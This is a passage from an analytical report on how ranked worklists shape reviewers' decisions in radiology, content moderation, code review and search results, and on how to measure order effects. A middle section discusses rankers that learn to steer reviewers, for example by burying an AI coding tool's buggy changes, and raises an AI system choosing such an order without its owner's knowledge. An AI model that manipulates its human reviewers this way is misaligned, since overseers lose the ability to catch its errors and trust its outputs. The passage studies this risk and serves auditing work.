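Agarwal and colleagues reviewed two triage studies, which measured how quickly radiologists reported head scans. They write that it is unknown whether knowing about the sorting affects radiologists' performance in the long run. They also cite earlier mammography research in which software that marked suspicious areas made radiologists less accurate. This shows that an AI's opinion can harm a radiologist's judgment, but the software in that research marked the images rather than changing their order.

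None of the mammography experiments described earlier sorted women by an AI's suspicion of cancer, and LungIMPACT's main accuracy results don't settle whether rank changes the standard reviewers apply. The fall from 84% to 46% in the head-scan example is therefore calculated rather than measured. The Boston study provides the closest measurement, and a ranked list can create almost the same contrast in prevalence within a single shift.

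## Coverage: what moderators never see, and how the ranker learns from what they do

Hospitals expect a report on every scan, so a low rank affects when and how a radiologist reads it. On a large social media platform, a low rank can mean that no moderator ever sees the post.

In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe the moderation system at Facebook, where they built a simulator of it. A post joins a queue when a user reports it or when software suspects that it breaks a rule. The usual formulas for waiting lines assume that staff can keep up with arrivals, but they write that Facebook's staff can't. Moving one post forward can therefore mean that another is never reviewed, whereas moving a scan forward in a hospital only makes other patients wait longer.

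Waits can grow quickly even before a team falls behind. In one simulated example, giving reviewers in Texas a second queue raised the share of time they were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision from about 3 minutes to 22. If posts arrived faster than reviewers could handle them, the backlog would keep growing until posts were too old for many people to see.

### What one moderator can reach in a shift

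Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student, studied moderators in India who review posts from the Americas, Europe and the Middle East. They typically had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That allows about 19 seconds per item if they take no breaks.

Suppose 10,000 posts are waiting for one such moderator, and 200 of them (2%) break a rule. The moderator reaches 1,500 posts and doesn't see the other 85%. The table compares how many violations the moderator reaches with a good ranker, which puts 80% of them in the top 1,500, and with a mediocre one, which puts 40% there.

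| Order | Violations reached | Violations unseen | Share of unseen posts that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranker | 160 | 40 | 0.5% |
| Mediocre ranker | 80 | 120 | 1.4% |
| Random | 30 | 170 | 2.0% |

The moderator opens these violations but will still decide some of them wrongly. The moderator makes no decision on the rest. The post at position 1,501 gets no review, although its score may be almost identical to that of the post at 1,500, which does.

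A good ranker also makes extra staff look less useful. In random order, a second moderator would reach another 30 violations. With the good ranker, a second moderator would reach only about seven, if the remaining 40 are spread evenly through the tail. A company that judged its staffing by the number of violations found would have little reason to pay someone to read further down the list.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, cite an estimate of 600 to 800 items a day per moderator, which would cover only 6% to 8% of the 10,000 posts. They also tested rankers on 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, each labeled by three people. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No software could reliably identify the hateful tweets on its own, but the best rankers placed about half of them in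 the top 3.2% of scores.

Out of 10,000 tweets, that would put 14 or 15 of the 29 hateful ones among the first 320. A moderator spending 19 seconds on each tweet could review those 320 in under two hours. The other half of the hateful tweets would be scattered through the remaining 9,680, about one in every 670.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated how much hate speech Twitter's reported staff could review if they reviewed the highest-scoring tweets first. Coverage ranged from about 1% of hateful tweets in Spanish to 25% in German. The simulation assumed that three people would review each tweet, which is more than many platforms require, so the same staff might cover more in practice.

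The researchers checked the real tweets five months after posting and found about 80% of the hateful ones still online. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and wide engagement did not make removal more likely. This doesn't look like a system that put the most harmful posts first, but the data can't separate tweets that no moderator saw from those a moderator saw and left up.

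### How Meta orders its queue

Meta ranks content for review by three factors, which it calls severity, virality and likelihood of violating. Tech Brew's *Facebook Shifts Moderation Queue to Machine Learning Systems* reports that this ranking replaced roughly chronological review at Facebook in 2020, and that Facebook had previously used AI mainly to flag and remove blatant violations.

Meta says its moderators used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them harmless or only mildly harmful. Under the newer system, software handles some of those reports by itself, so reporting a post no longer guarantees that a person will look at it. Meta says it also made the change because many of the moderators' earlier decisions were of little use for training its software. The ranking is therefore partly a way to collect useful labels.

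In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would narrow its automated detection to focus on illegal and high-severity violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for a user's report before acting. Tonneau and colleagues cite the announcement when they describe platforms that cut back human review in the name of free expression.

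The announcement didn't explain how Meta would order the posts that still reached moderators, but no ranker can prioritize a post that never enters the queue. For milder violations, coverage now depends more on whether users report them, and if every member of a private group approves of a post, perhaps nobody will report it.

### How the weights decide which harms people see

Meta names its three factors but not how much each one counts. The simulation by Tonneau and colleagues uses a formula that shows why the weights matter:

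score = h × log(1 + e)

Here h is the software's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how hateful a tweet is, and e is the number of likes, replies and shares in its first ten minutes. Suppose one tweet has an h of 0.9 and two interactions, while another has an h of 0.3 and 50 interactions. With natural logarithms, the first scores 0.99 and the second 1.18, so moderators see the second tweet first despite its lower h.

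A tweet with no interactions scores zero however hateful it is, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. About 67% of hateful tweets had no interactions in their first ten minutes, so the formula would put them at the bottom, tied with harmless tweets that also had no interactions.

Ranking by engagement is a sensible choice for a platform that wants to reduce how much hate its users see. The 11% of hateful tweets with the most engagement received 80% of all engagement with hateful tweets. Across the eight languages, Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of that engagement would cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, while reviewing 80% of hateful tweets would cost 16.6%. But a threat can do harm even if only the person it threatens reads it, and part of the money saved by ranking by engagement comes from not reviewing such posts.

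The ranker also relies on estimates for much of what it weighs. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) points out that the harm from leaving a post in the queue depends on how many people will view it, which is uncertain. Makhijani and colleagues add that nobody knows how severe a post is until someone reviews it. If the ranker underestimates the severity of a kind of post, giving severity more weight will move those posts further down the queue.

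Makhijani and colleagues also describe a measure called review value, which compares the bad experiences a review prevents with the effort it takes. Suppose reviewing a short text takes 15 seconds and prevents 10 bad experiences, while reviewing a video takes two minutes and prevents 60. Reviewing the text prevents 40 a minute and reviewing the video prevents 30, so the text goes first, although the video does six times as much harm. When review time is limited, this order prevents more harm in total. It also means that long videos and posts that need context have to be more harmful than others to get the same priority.

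### When moderators choose their own order

In Facebook's simulator, reviewers always take the highest-priority item they are qualified to judge, but real moderators may not. Watching through shared screens, Chatterjee saw moderators in India pick items they could assess quickly and leave the complex ones waiting. If the ranker also favors quick reviews, it places complex posts lower in the queue, and moderators may then skip them as well. A simulation in which reviewers always follow the ranking would overestimate how many complex posts get reviewed.

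Volunteer moderators on Reddit, a site made up of separate communities, have more freedom. Their queue, the modqueue, collects posts and comments that users have reported or software has filtered. Moderators can re-sort it in newer versions of the site, and in any version they can open items in any order. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 moderators, 106 of whom used the queue.

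Fifty-six of those 106 described working straight through the list as at least part of their approach. One wrote that "the order is irrelevant" because the goal is to review every report. Others chose their own order. Some started with the newest reports to deal with trouble as it happened, while others started with the oldest because that seemed fairer. They disagreed about whether people's reports should come before automatic ones, and whether posts should come before comments. Some cleared the obvious cases first, and some left items they were unsure about for a colleague.

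Reordering tools didn't always help. One moderator tried sorting by number of reports, found that it didn't work well, and went back to sorting by newest first. Moderators who still used the oldest version of the site, which has few sorting options, averaged 7.1 years of experience, compared with 4.7 for users of the newer website. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan conclude that Reddit's changes to the queue often don't fit the way moderators work.

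The survey suggests that people usually, but not always, follow the order they are given. Programmers gave similarly mixed answers about the order of files. But the survey relied on moderators' descriptions of their habits rather than records of what they opened, and Bajpai and Chandrasekharan did not aim to measure exact frequencies. Reddit's list also isn't sorted by how suspicious an AI rates each item. Moderators might override an order that looks arbitrary more readily than one that appears to reflect expert judgment.

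Ignoring the order is also easier for someone who can finish the list. One respondent usually had fewer than 150 items and cleared them in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each. A moderator who reaches only 15% of the queue can't make up for a bad order by reading to the end.

#### Giving everyone the same list

A shared order can also reduce coverage because several people may start on the same item. In the survey, 74.5% of respondents had experienced this, though most described it as rare or occasional. Some moderators started from the bottom or the middle of the list to avoid working on the same items as their colleagues.

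Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2024) had earlier simulated the problem in *Modeling the Modqueue*. Teams of two to ten moderators worked through 100 reports, each of which took five units of time. Every moderator saw the same list and opened the first unfinished report 60% of the time and the second otherwise. Without collisions, ten moderators could have finished in 50 units, but they took 208 on average. Each opened about 60 reports and completed only ten.

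Showing half the team the list in reverse cut the average completion time by 36%, and giving each moderator a different random order cut it by 54%. In another version, the researchers spread toxic reports through the list because moderators had been seeing up to about five in a row. This shortened the runs in some setups but lengthened them in others. Moderators who skipped a report that a colleague was already reading sometimes skipped a harmless one that would have given them a break.

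As Bajpai and Chandrasekharan recognize, the simulation exaggerates the number of collisions because nobody in it looks past the second unfinished report. It also makes random order look better than it would be on a large platform, because the simulated team always finishes the list and so loses nothing by reading an urgent report last. With a permanent backlog, random order would still save moderators from duplicating work, but they would no longer reach the worst posts first.

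#### No experiment on moderators' verdicts

No public experiment appears to have given moderators the same posts in different orders and compared their verdicts. Makhijani and colleagues explain that even simpler tests are hard to run at Facebook because each reviewer can work on several queues. A change to one queue therefore affects the others, which makes the comparison less clear.

The order in which moderators see cases could plausibly affect their verdicts, because many cases are open to dispute. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) found that about one case in seven was disputed in 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities. But moderators can disagree because a rule is vague or a post is ambiguous, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of order. The evidence that order changes verdicts still comes from laboratory studies and other professions.

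### How a blind spot survives retraining

When moderators' decisions train the next ranker, a gap in coverage can last. Suppose that of the 200 violations among the 10,000 posts, 100 contain well-known slurs and 100 use a new coded phrase that the ranker scores as harmless. The ranker puts 90 of the posts with slurs in the top 1,500 and none of the posts with the coded phrase.

The moderator reviews the top 1,500 and labels 90 of them as violations. The company trains a new ranker on those 1,500 labels. None of them shows that the coded phrase breaks a rule, so the new ranker doesn't learn to score it higher. The next day the phrase again ranks too low for anyone to review, and the next set of labels has the same gap.

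The ranker found 90 of the 200 violations, or 45%. From its own records, the company would calculate 100%, because all 90 violations it recorded were in the top 1,500 and nobody labeled the posts containing the other 110.

The blind spot could even grow if innocent posts that contain the phrase sometimes reach the top for other reasons. The moderator would correctly label them as harmless, and the ranker might then learn to treat the phrase as a sign that a post is safe.

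Platforms can create the same gap before any ranking. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes a common rule with two thresholds. Software removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends only the rest to moderators. Posts with the coded phrase would fall below the lower threshold and stay up without review.

Hospital worklists have some protection against this because a radiologist eventually reads the low-ranked scans too. Those scans still get labels, though the labels may be less accurate.

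#### Selective labels

Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing it for machine learning in 2017. Bail is a standard example. A court can observe whether a defendant commits a crime while awaiting trial only if a judge releases them, so the records can't show what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

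In medicine, where the problem has a longer history, it is called verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they will misjudge how accurate their first test is. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields where researchers have found selective labels, along with hiring, policing and credit.

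Statisticians can often correct for uneven sampling by giving more weight to cases that were unlikely to get a label. If a kind of post has a one-in-ten chance of review, each reviewed example counts as ten. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the usual methods require every case to have some chance of selection, which is rarely true under selective labels. Weighting can't correct for posts that have no chance of review, because there are no labeled examples of them to weight.

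#### The runaway loop in policing

The loop can get worse when the system also uses the number of violations it finds to estimate where violations occur. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but police records show 11 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. Software sends a patrol to the neighborhood with more recorded crime. The officers find a crime there, the count becomes 12 to 10, and the software sends them back. The gap widens every day, and the police learn nothing about the second neighborhood.

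In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used a more general mathematical model to prove why police can keep returning to the same neighborhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Including crimes reported by residents weakened this feedback loop but could not remove it. The researchers stopped it by making crimes found in heavily patrolled areas count for less in the software's input data.

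User reports, like residents' reports to the police, bring in cases that the AI would have missed. Meta has relied more on them since January 2025, which may weaken the feedback loop for milder violations. But users report what they notice and dislike, so their reports won't expose the coded phrase if they don't understand it or if they approve of it.

#### Breaking the loop with random samples

A random sample gives every post some chance of review. Suppose the moderator reads the top 1,400 posts each day, plus 100 chosen at random from the tail of 8,600. Each post in the tail has a 1-in-86 chance of review. If 100 coded posts land in the tail each day, the moderator would see about 35 coded posts from the tail in 30 days.

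Those 35 labels give the next ranker its first evidence that the phrase breaks a rule. Each label also stands for 86 posts, so the gap is about 3,000 posts in the month, or 100 a day. The drawback is that nobody reviews the posts in positions 1,401 to 1,500 unless the sample happens to include them. These are the least suspicious of the posts that the moderator would otherwise have read.

Platforms can get training data from outside their ordinary queue. Makhijani and colleagues mention that Facebook divides its reviewers' time between enforcing the rules and labeling content to train its software. Labeling randomly chosen posts would break the loop, but it matters whether the company samples posts or views. Facebook reports hate speech as a share of all views, and a sample of views will rarely include a post that hardly anyone sees.

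Lykouris and Weng object that setting aside a fixed number of reviewers for labeling can waste time when the queue is busy. They propose a second queue that holds at most one post, so it can't crowd out ordinary work. When the software's predictions for a type of post are so uncertain that it could make serious mistakes, it sends one post of that type to this queue, and reviewers take it first. In their simulations, this worked better than a method that chose posts for review without considering how the labels would improve later decisions.

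Sending reviewers the items the software is least certain about uses their time more efficiently than random sampling, if the software's uncertainty estimates are accurate. When a coded phrase looks like ordinary harmless speech, the software may misclassify it with high confidence and never send it for labeling. Random sampling can still select such posts because it doesn't depend on the software's confidence.

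Neither method guarantees accurate labels. Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer always sees how harmful a post really is, but the neighboring posts may change a moderator's standard. If the moderator reads all 100 random posts together at the end of a shift, after a long run of harmless posts, that order could bias the new labels and, through them, the next ranker. Mixing the random posts unmarked among the top 1,400 would at least let the moderator judge both groups under the same conditions.

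## When ordering becomes steering, and how much it could change

Suppose a software company uses a ranker to put the most suspicious code changes first, and changes written by an AI coding tool keep landing near the bottom, where reviewers find fewer bugs. This ordering could have at least three very different causes.

The steering could be an accidental side effect. The company trained the ranker on old bugs, nearly all in code written by people, so the ranker gives low scores to code that looks different. The training did not use reviewers' reactions.

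The ordering could be a learned bias that nobody intended. The company tried several versions of the ranker and kept the one that reviewers agreed with most often. Reviewers object less to changes they read late, so the version that put more buggy changes at the bottom got the most agreement.

The order could also be deliberate. A vendor that sells both the ranker and the coding tool might set the ranker to treat the coding tool leniently. In principle, an AI system capable of planning could choose such an order without its owner's knowledge.

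The same bugs get through in the accidental, learned and deliberate cases, but only the last two are steering. Each case needs a different remedy. Better training examples would help in the accidental case. They would fix the learned bias only temporarily, because it would return as long as the company rewarded agreement. In the deliberate case, the owner may not want to fix the problem.

### How training can reward influence over reviewers

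Rewarding a ranker for agreeing with experts seems sensible because a ranker whose scores match their decisions is probably accurate, but agreement also rises when the experts get worse at spotting the ranker's mistakes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the same problem in systems that recommend articles. Such a system can predict clicks more accurately by getting better at prediction or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict.

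Suppose a ranker scores 100 posts as harmless, but 20 of them break a rule. Moderators who see these posts early in a shift catch 12 of the 20, so they disagree with the ranker 12 times. Moderators who see them late catch only 7. If both groups correctly clear the other 80 posts, agreement with the ranker is 88% early in the shift and 93% late, entirely because the late reviewers miss five more violations. If nobody reaches the posts and the company counts unreviewed posts as agreements, agreement is 100%.

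Rewarding a low number of escalations (difficult cases that a moderator passes to a specialist) has the same flaw, because moderators escalate fewer hard cases if they see them too late to look closely or never see them.

These incentives don't always affect a ranker. If a company trains it once on last month's decisions, its later rankings can't change those decisions. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a system behaves as if the incentive weren't there, and they tested what might reveal it.

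One test was a game in which a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Cooperating cost half a point immediately and earned one point in the next round. A program that always cooperated would average 0 points a round, and one that never did would average −0.5. The researchers trained the programs to consider only the current round, so they should have learned not to cooperate. With the basic training method, the programs almost never cooperated.

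The researchers then added a method that trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Programs that happened to cooperate collected the delayed points, so they scored higher and the method copied them. Large groups of programs often ended up cooperating, although the reward hadn't changed. With another common method, Q-learning, programs kept cooperating in three of five runs even without this copying.

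A company does something similar if it tries several rankers for a month and keeps the one reviewers agree with most often. Even if each ranker learned only from old decisions, the comparison favors any ranker whose order made reviewers more likely to agree with it. This is an inference from Krueger and colleagues' result, since they did not test worklists or human reviewers.

The researchers simulated a news site where recommending an article increased readers' interest in its topic and affected whether they came back. Adding the copying method made the recommendations more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. At equal accuracy, copying caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Because the researchers built the influence on readers into the simulation, the result shows that a training method can amplify such an influence,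 but not how strong it is in real people.

As a remedy, they also tried repeatedly moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that a program rarely benefited from changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site, so an auditor shouldn't assume that rotating rankers among teams of reviewers would remove the incentive.

### When an AI ranks AI-written work

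A ranker can also favor work because of how it is written. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2025 that found language models' assessments were too optimistic, weak on subtle technical claims and biased toward surface writing quality. A polished AI-written report could therefore get a better score than its content deserves.

Self-preference is a more specific bias, in which a language model rates its own output above equally good work by a person or another model. The findings that Tan and colleagues cite do not separate it from a general liking for polished work. To separate the two, researchers need items of known quality, because a model that writes better code should receive better scores.

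Either bias changes a ranking only if it affects some items more than others. If a model scored every item one point too high, the order would stay the same. Tan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about which aspects of a research paper a person should check. In their mathematical model, a human check adds little on aspects where the AI is consistently too generous but still ranks papers as people would.

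If a ranker gives AI-written work undeserved good scores, the work moves up or down the list depending on the list's purpose. A code ranker puts suspicious changes first, so an AI-written change moves to the bottom, where its bugs are more likely to get through. A CV sorter puts strong candidates first, so the same bias moves an AI-written CV to the top, and an equally good CV written by a person may fall below the point where the committee stops reading.

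Code review carries another risk if the ranker and the coding tool use the same language model. They may share blind spots, and the ranker would then give low scores to the bugs that the tool tends to write. This would start by accident, but rewarding agreement could reinforce it.

### Search rankings and undecided voters

The best-known experiments on deliberately using order to steer people involve search results. In a 2015 paper, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested whether biased rankings could change how people would vote (reprinted in Epstein, 2023, *America's Digital Shield*).

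In the first four experiments, Americans read short biographies of two candidates in Australia's 2010 election, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine, which gave every group the same 30 real results on five pages and varied only their order. For one group, the results most favorable to Gillard came first and those most favorable to Abbott came last. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favored neither. Afterward, everyone chose a candidate again.

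In the second, third and fourth experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by placing one result for the other candidate near the top. The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 election, with three real candidates and no neutral group.

| Participants | Increase in votes for the favored candidate | Showed no awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|
| 102 in San Diego, bias undisguised | 48.4% | 75% |
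| 102 in San Diego, light disguise | 63.3% | 85% |
| 102 in San Diego, stronger disguise | 36.7% | 100% |
| 2,100 across the US | 37.1% | 91.4% |
| 2,150 in India | 10.6% | 99.5% |

These increases are easy to misread because they are relative to the number of people who initially chose the favored candidate. In the large American experiment, 701 of the 1,400 people in the two biased groups initially chose the candidate their list would favor, and 961 did afterward. The extra 260 are 37.1% of the 701 but only 18.6% of the 1,400. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig objects that the measure adds together shifts toward opposing candidates, although a real manipulator would favor only one.

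Epstein and Robertson at one point describe the measure as the share of voters swayed, but Zweig is right that it isn't. It is more useful for estimating the effect on a two-candidate election. Each switched vote changes the margin by two votes, so a net switch of 18.6% changes the margin among these voters by about 37 percentage points.

A simpler comparison uses only the votes after the search. Gillard received 70% of votes from people whose list favored her, 54% from the control group and 33% from people whose list favored Abbott. Compared with the neutral order, the list favoring Gillard raised her share by about 16 percentage points, and the list favoring Abbott lowered it by about 21.

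The effect in India was much smaller. Zweig calculates that each candidate gained 2% to 4% of all voters in the group whose list favored them. These participants already knew the candidates well. In the large American experiment, the increase was also smaller among people who said they were familiar with the candidates (19.3%) than among those who weren't (38.7%). *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern among 483 people who used search results and AI-generated podcasts. Their attitudes changed less on highly controversial topics, where people tend to hold strong views, than on moderately controversial ones.

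Epstein and Robertson raised the Indian figure from 10.6% to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who had moved against the favored candidate. They reasoned that a search company could identify such people and avoid showing them biased results. But they chose whom to leave out by how people had responded, so the higher figure is not a fair estimate of the effect on voters in general. The often-quoted 80% figure comes from moderate Republicans in the large American experiment, one of many subgroups the researchers examined. Zweig, who mistakenly attributes it to the Indian experiment, points out that testing many subgroups will produce some extreme results by chance.

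#### How many people noticed

To avoid suggesting an answer, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" participants, and counted those who then described a bias. They acknowledge that this probably missed some people who noticed the bias. Disguise also affects how many people notice. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024), 38.2% of people shown undisguised biased results about artificial intelligence noticed the bias.

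Noticing the bias in the rankings did not protect people from it. In the large American experiment, votes for the favored candidate rose 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and 36.3% among the rest. Epstein and Robertson suggest that awareness may strengthen the effect, but the confidence interval for those who noticed runs from 32.4% to 57.6%, so the two groups may not differ.

An explicit warning did help. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 2015 British election in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017) and found an increase of 39.0%. A banner warning of the bias reduced it to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the two sides eliminated the effect.

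#### Whether the effect would carry over

Epstein and Li found increases of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% on three topics unrelated to elections. Epstein took part in both this study and the British one, but independent critics also accept that the experiments found a real effect. In The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* (2015), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Kaiser Fung write that they expected noise but found all 60 comparisons in the original paper went in the predicted direction. They doubt that the effect would be as large in real elections. The rankings were far more biased than ordinary search results, and participants who were questioned, told to search and questioned again may have assumed that they should update their answers.

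Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, asked whether search order matters because people give more weight to highly ranked results or because they read more of them. The researchers gave 364 people with mild opinions a list of ten results on a debated topic, five on each side. Attitude change did not differ significantly between lists with little, moderate and extreme ranking bias. Among the 77 people who read the same number of results from each side, it made no difference which side came first.

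However, the main test measured only how far opinions moved, not in which direction. With the most biased order, people who saw supporting results first moved 0.50 points toward the supporting side on a seven-point scale, and on average 74% of the results they opened were supportive. People who saw opposing results first moved 0.17 points away from the supporting side, and on average 32% of the results they opened were supportive. The comparison of directions was unplanned, but it suggests that order did affect opinions, mainly by changing what people read.

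The order of a worklist has less scope to influence reviewers who must open every item and decide each one separately. The voting experiments are more relevant to an investigator who reads part of a ranked file of evidence and then makes one decision about an account. The order can influence that decision even if the investigator judges every document correctly.

### Why an agenda can have more power than a worklist

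Order can sometimes determine a decision. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) describe a large flying club they belonged to, which had to vote on its aircraft fleet. They argue that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they didn't yet know how wide the range of such circumstances was.

For example, three members vote on fleets A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. In two-way votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

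The club votes on two fleets first and then puts the winner against the third. If it starts with A against B, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can make any of the three win without changing anyone's preferences.

Voters who look ahead can sometimes resist. If the club starts with A against B, the first member can foresee that A would then lose to C. By voting for B instead, this member makes B the final winner. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes earlier theories in which such strategic voting greatly reduces the agenda setter's power. It then shows that this power grows again, even with strategic voters, if the setter can use every type of agenda that ordinary parliamentary practice allows.

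The agenda has this power because each vote removes an option from the next vote. Clearing one scan doesn't remove another from a radiologist's list, so order can influence the radiologist's judgment but can't determine the result in the same way. Worklists are more like agendas when items compete. A hiring committee with five interview places may fill them with decent candidates near the top of the list and have none left for a better one further down.

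### How large the effect of order could be

We can compare the routes by how much a truly positive item's chance of detection falls if a ranker puts it in the worst position instead of a random one.

In the code-review experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers found one bug 61% of the time when its file came first and 36% when it came last. If detection falls linearly across the five files, reviewers would find the bug about 48% of the time when its file is placed at random, so putting it last would lower detection by about 12 percentage points. The result for the other bug wasn't clear enough to support an estimate.

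The straight line is an assumption, because the experiment tested only the first and last positions. The worst position lowers detection by 20 points if detection stays at 61% until the last file, but by only 5 points if it falls to 36% right after the first.

Fatigue appears to matter much less, at least in mammography. In the Norwegian model, sensitivity falls by about one point between positions 10 and 60, so placing a case late in that range rather than at random lowers sensitivity by about half a point. Between positions 10 and 300, sensitivity falls by about six points, so the loss is about three. The English data showed no clear decline.

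For coverage, the calculation needs only c, the share of the list that reviewers reach, and d, the chance that they recognize a positive item once they open it. In a random order, a positive item's chance of detection is c × d. If the item is ranked below the point where reviewers stop, its chance is zero. When reviewers reach 15% of the list and recognize 80% of the positives they open, ranking an item below that point therefore lowers its chance of detection by 12 percentage points. If they reach half the list, the drop is 40 points.

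The table ranks the routes by their possible size.

| Route | Cost of the worst position compared with a random one | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 12 points if reviewers reach 15% of the list, 40 if they reach half | Reviewers recognize 80% of the positives they open |
| Judgment | Up to 38 points in the head-scan calculation, but not measured | Reviewers adjust fully to how rare positives are |
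| Attention | 12 points for one bug, unclear for the other | Detection falls in a straight line |
| Fatigue | 0.5 to 3 points | The decline in the Norwegian model is due to position |
| Delay | No effect on the decision itself | Reviewers read everything equally well |

Coverage ranks first because it can eliminate the chance of detection entirely. Judgment's rank is much less certain because the 38 points come from a theoretical model, and reviewers who get no feedback may barely change their standard or may even become more lenient. Attention has the best experimental evidence, though it comes from a single experiment with two bugs. Delay ranks last only because the table measures decisions, and a correct decision can still come too late for a patient with a stroke.

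The estimates for attention, judgment and fatigue shouldn't be added together. The code-review experiment measured the total effect of a file's position, which may already include changes in the reviewers' standards and any fatigue.

These are also estimates for a single item, and a ranker can't put every positive item last. If all five files contained equally hard bugs and only position affected detection, reviewers would find the same number on average in any order, but the order would change which bugs they found. A steering ranker could therefore seriously harm a small group of cases while barely affecting the overall results.

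In the earlier example of a moderator with 10,000 posts, a good ranker let the moderator reach 160 of 200 violations. Suppose 20 of the 200 are threats against one group, and the moderator would normally reach 16 of them. If the ranker put all 20 too low for review, the moderator would reach about 144 violations. Coverage of those threats would fall from 80% to zero, but overall coverage would fall only from 80% to 72%, which might look like an ordinary drop in accuracy.

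### Whether any ranker has been shown to steer

No public study appears to have shown that a ranker in real use steers its reviewers. The voting experiments used a mock search engine that the researchers had deliberately biased, and Krueger and colleagues used simulations. Epstein and Robertson suggest that ordinary search rankings may already have affected close elections without anyone intending it, but their experiments didn't examine the results a real search company showed voters.

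Meta and the CV sorter both use reviewers' decisions to improve their ranking, so some of the conditions for learned steering exist. That alone doesn't show that either system gains from influencing those decisions. It depends on what the training rewards, how the developers choose between versions, and how they count items that nobody reviewed. Outsiders usually can't see these details.

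## Measuring what order does to reviewers

A company that runs a ranked worklist usually records each item's position and the reviewer's decision. As with the parole judges, comparing early decisions with late ones won't reveal an order effect, because the early and late cases themselves differ.

Suppose reviewers mark 48% of items at position 1 as positive and 3% of items at position 40. The log would look the same whether positives were 16 times as common at position 1, reviewers were 16 times as likely to catch them there, or both effects contributed to the gap.

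Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) prove in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that a type of model search companies use to learn from clicks can't recover the effects of position when the order is fixed and each item has its own relevance number. The model adds the item's relevance number to a number for its position. If each item only ever appears at one position, an analyst can raise the position number and lower the relevance number by the same amount without changing any prediction, so a larger log doesn't help. Simulations in the paper's extended abstract confirm this result.

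An auditor who can't change the list could compare similar items that landed at different positions. Hager and colleagues show that this can work, but only if the auditor's model describes the items and the users well. If it doesn't, a better ranker can increase the error in the estimated effect of position. For example, a ranker might use patients' earlier scans, which the auditor's model lacks. Low-ranked patients would then be healthier than they look to the auditor, who would wrongly attribute the lack of findings to position. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning positions at random.

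### Randomizing days or single items

The simplest experiment switches the ranker on and off by day, as LungIMPACT did with prioritization. The software scores every item every day but orders the worklist by score only on "on" days. Among items with equally low scores, the auditor can then compare those that reviewers read late because of the ranker with those they read in order of arrival. This measures the total effect of order, including delay and coverage, but doesn't separate the causes.

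Items from the same day share staff and a backlog, so 50 positives from one day carry less information than 50 spread over 50 days. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of positives per day and r measures how alike results from the same day are. With 50 positives a day and an r of 0.02, the test needs about twice as many positives. Unread items also carry over from one day to the next, so it is better to use longer blocks and leave the first day of each out of the analysis.

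The software can also leave the ranker on and give a small random share of items a random position. Chance determines which of these items come early, so any difference between early and late ones is an order effect. Most of the urgent items keep their priority. The randomly placed items still have ranked neighbors, so the test includes any effect those neighbors have on the reviewer's standard. But few of the randomly placed items will be positive. If 0.6% of 100,000 X-rays show cancer, a 5% random share contains about 30 cancers.

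With either design, the auditor needs to know which items were truly positive, and finding out may take a second reading or months of follow-up. The auditor also needs a record of the order in which reviewers opened the items. In the English mammography trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used software that detected when readers moved cases. They also repeated their analysis for sessions of different lengths, in case readers who chose long sessions were faster or stricter from the start.

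### Random swaps and the position model

Search researchers have a simple model of how position affects what people find. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used it for clicks on search results. Applied to a worklist, it becomes:

P(caught) = P(position examined) × P(caught if examined)

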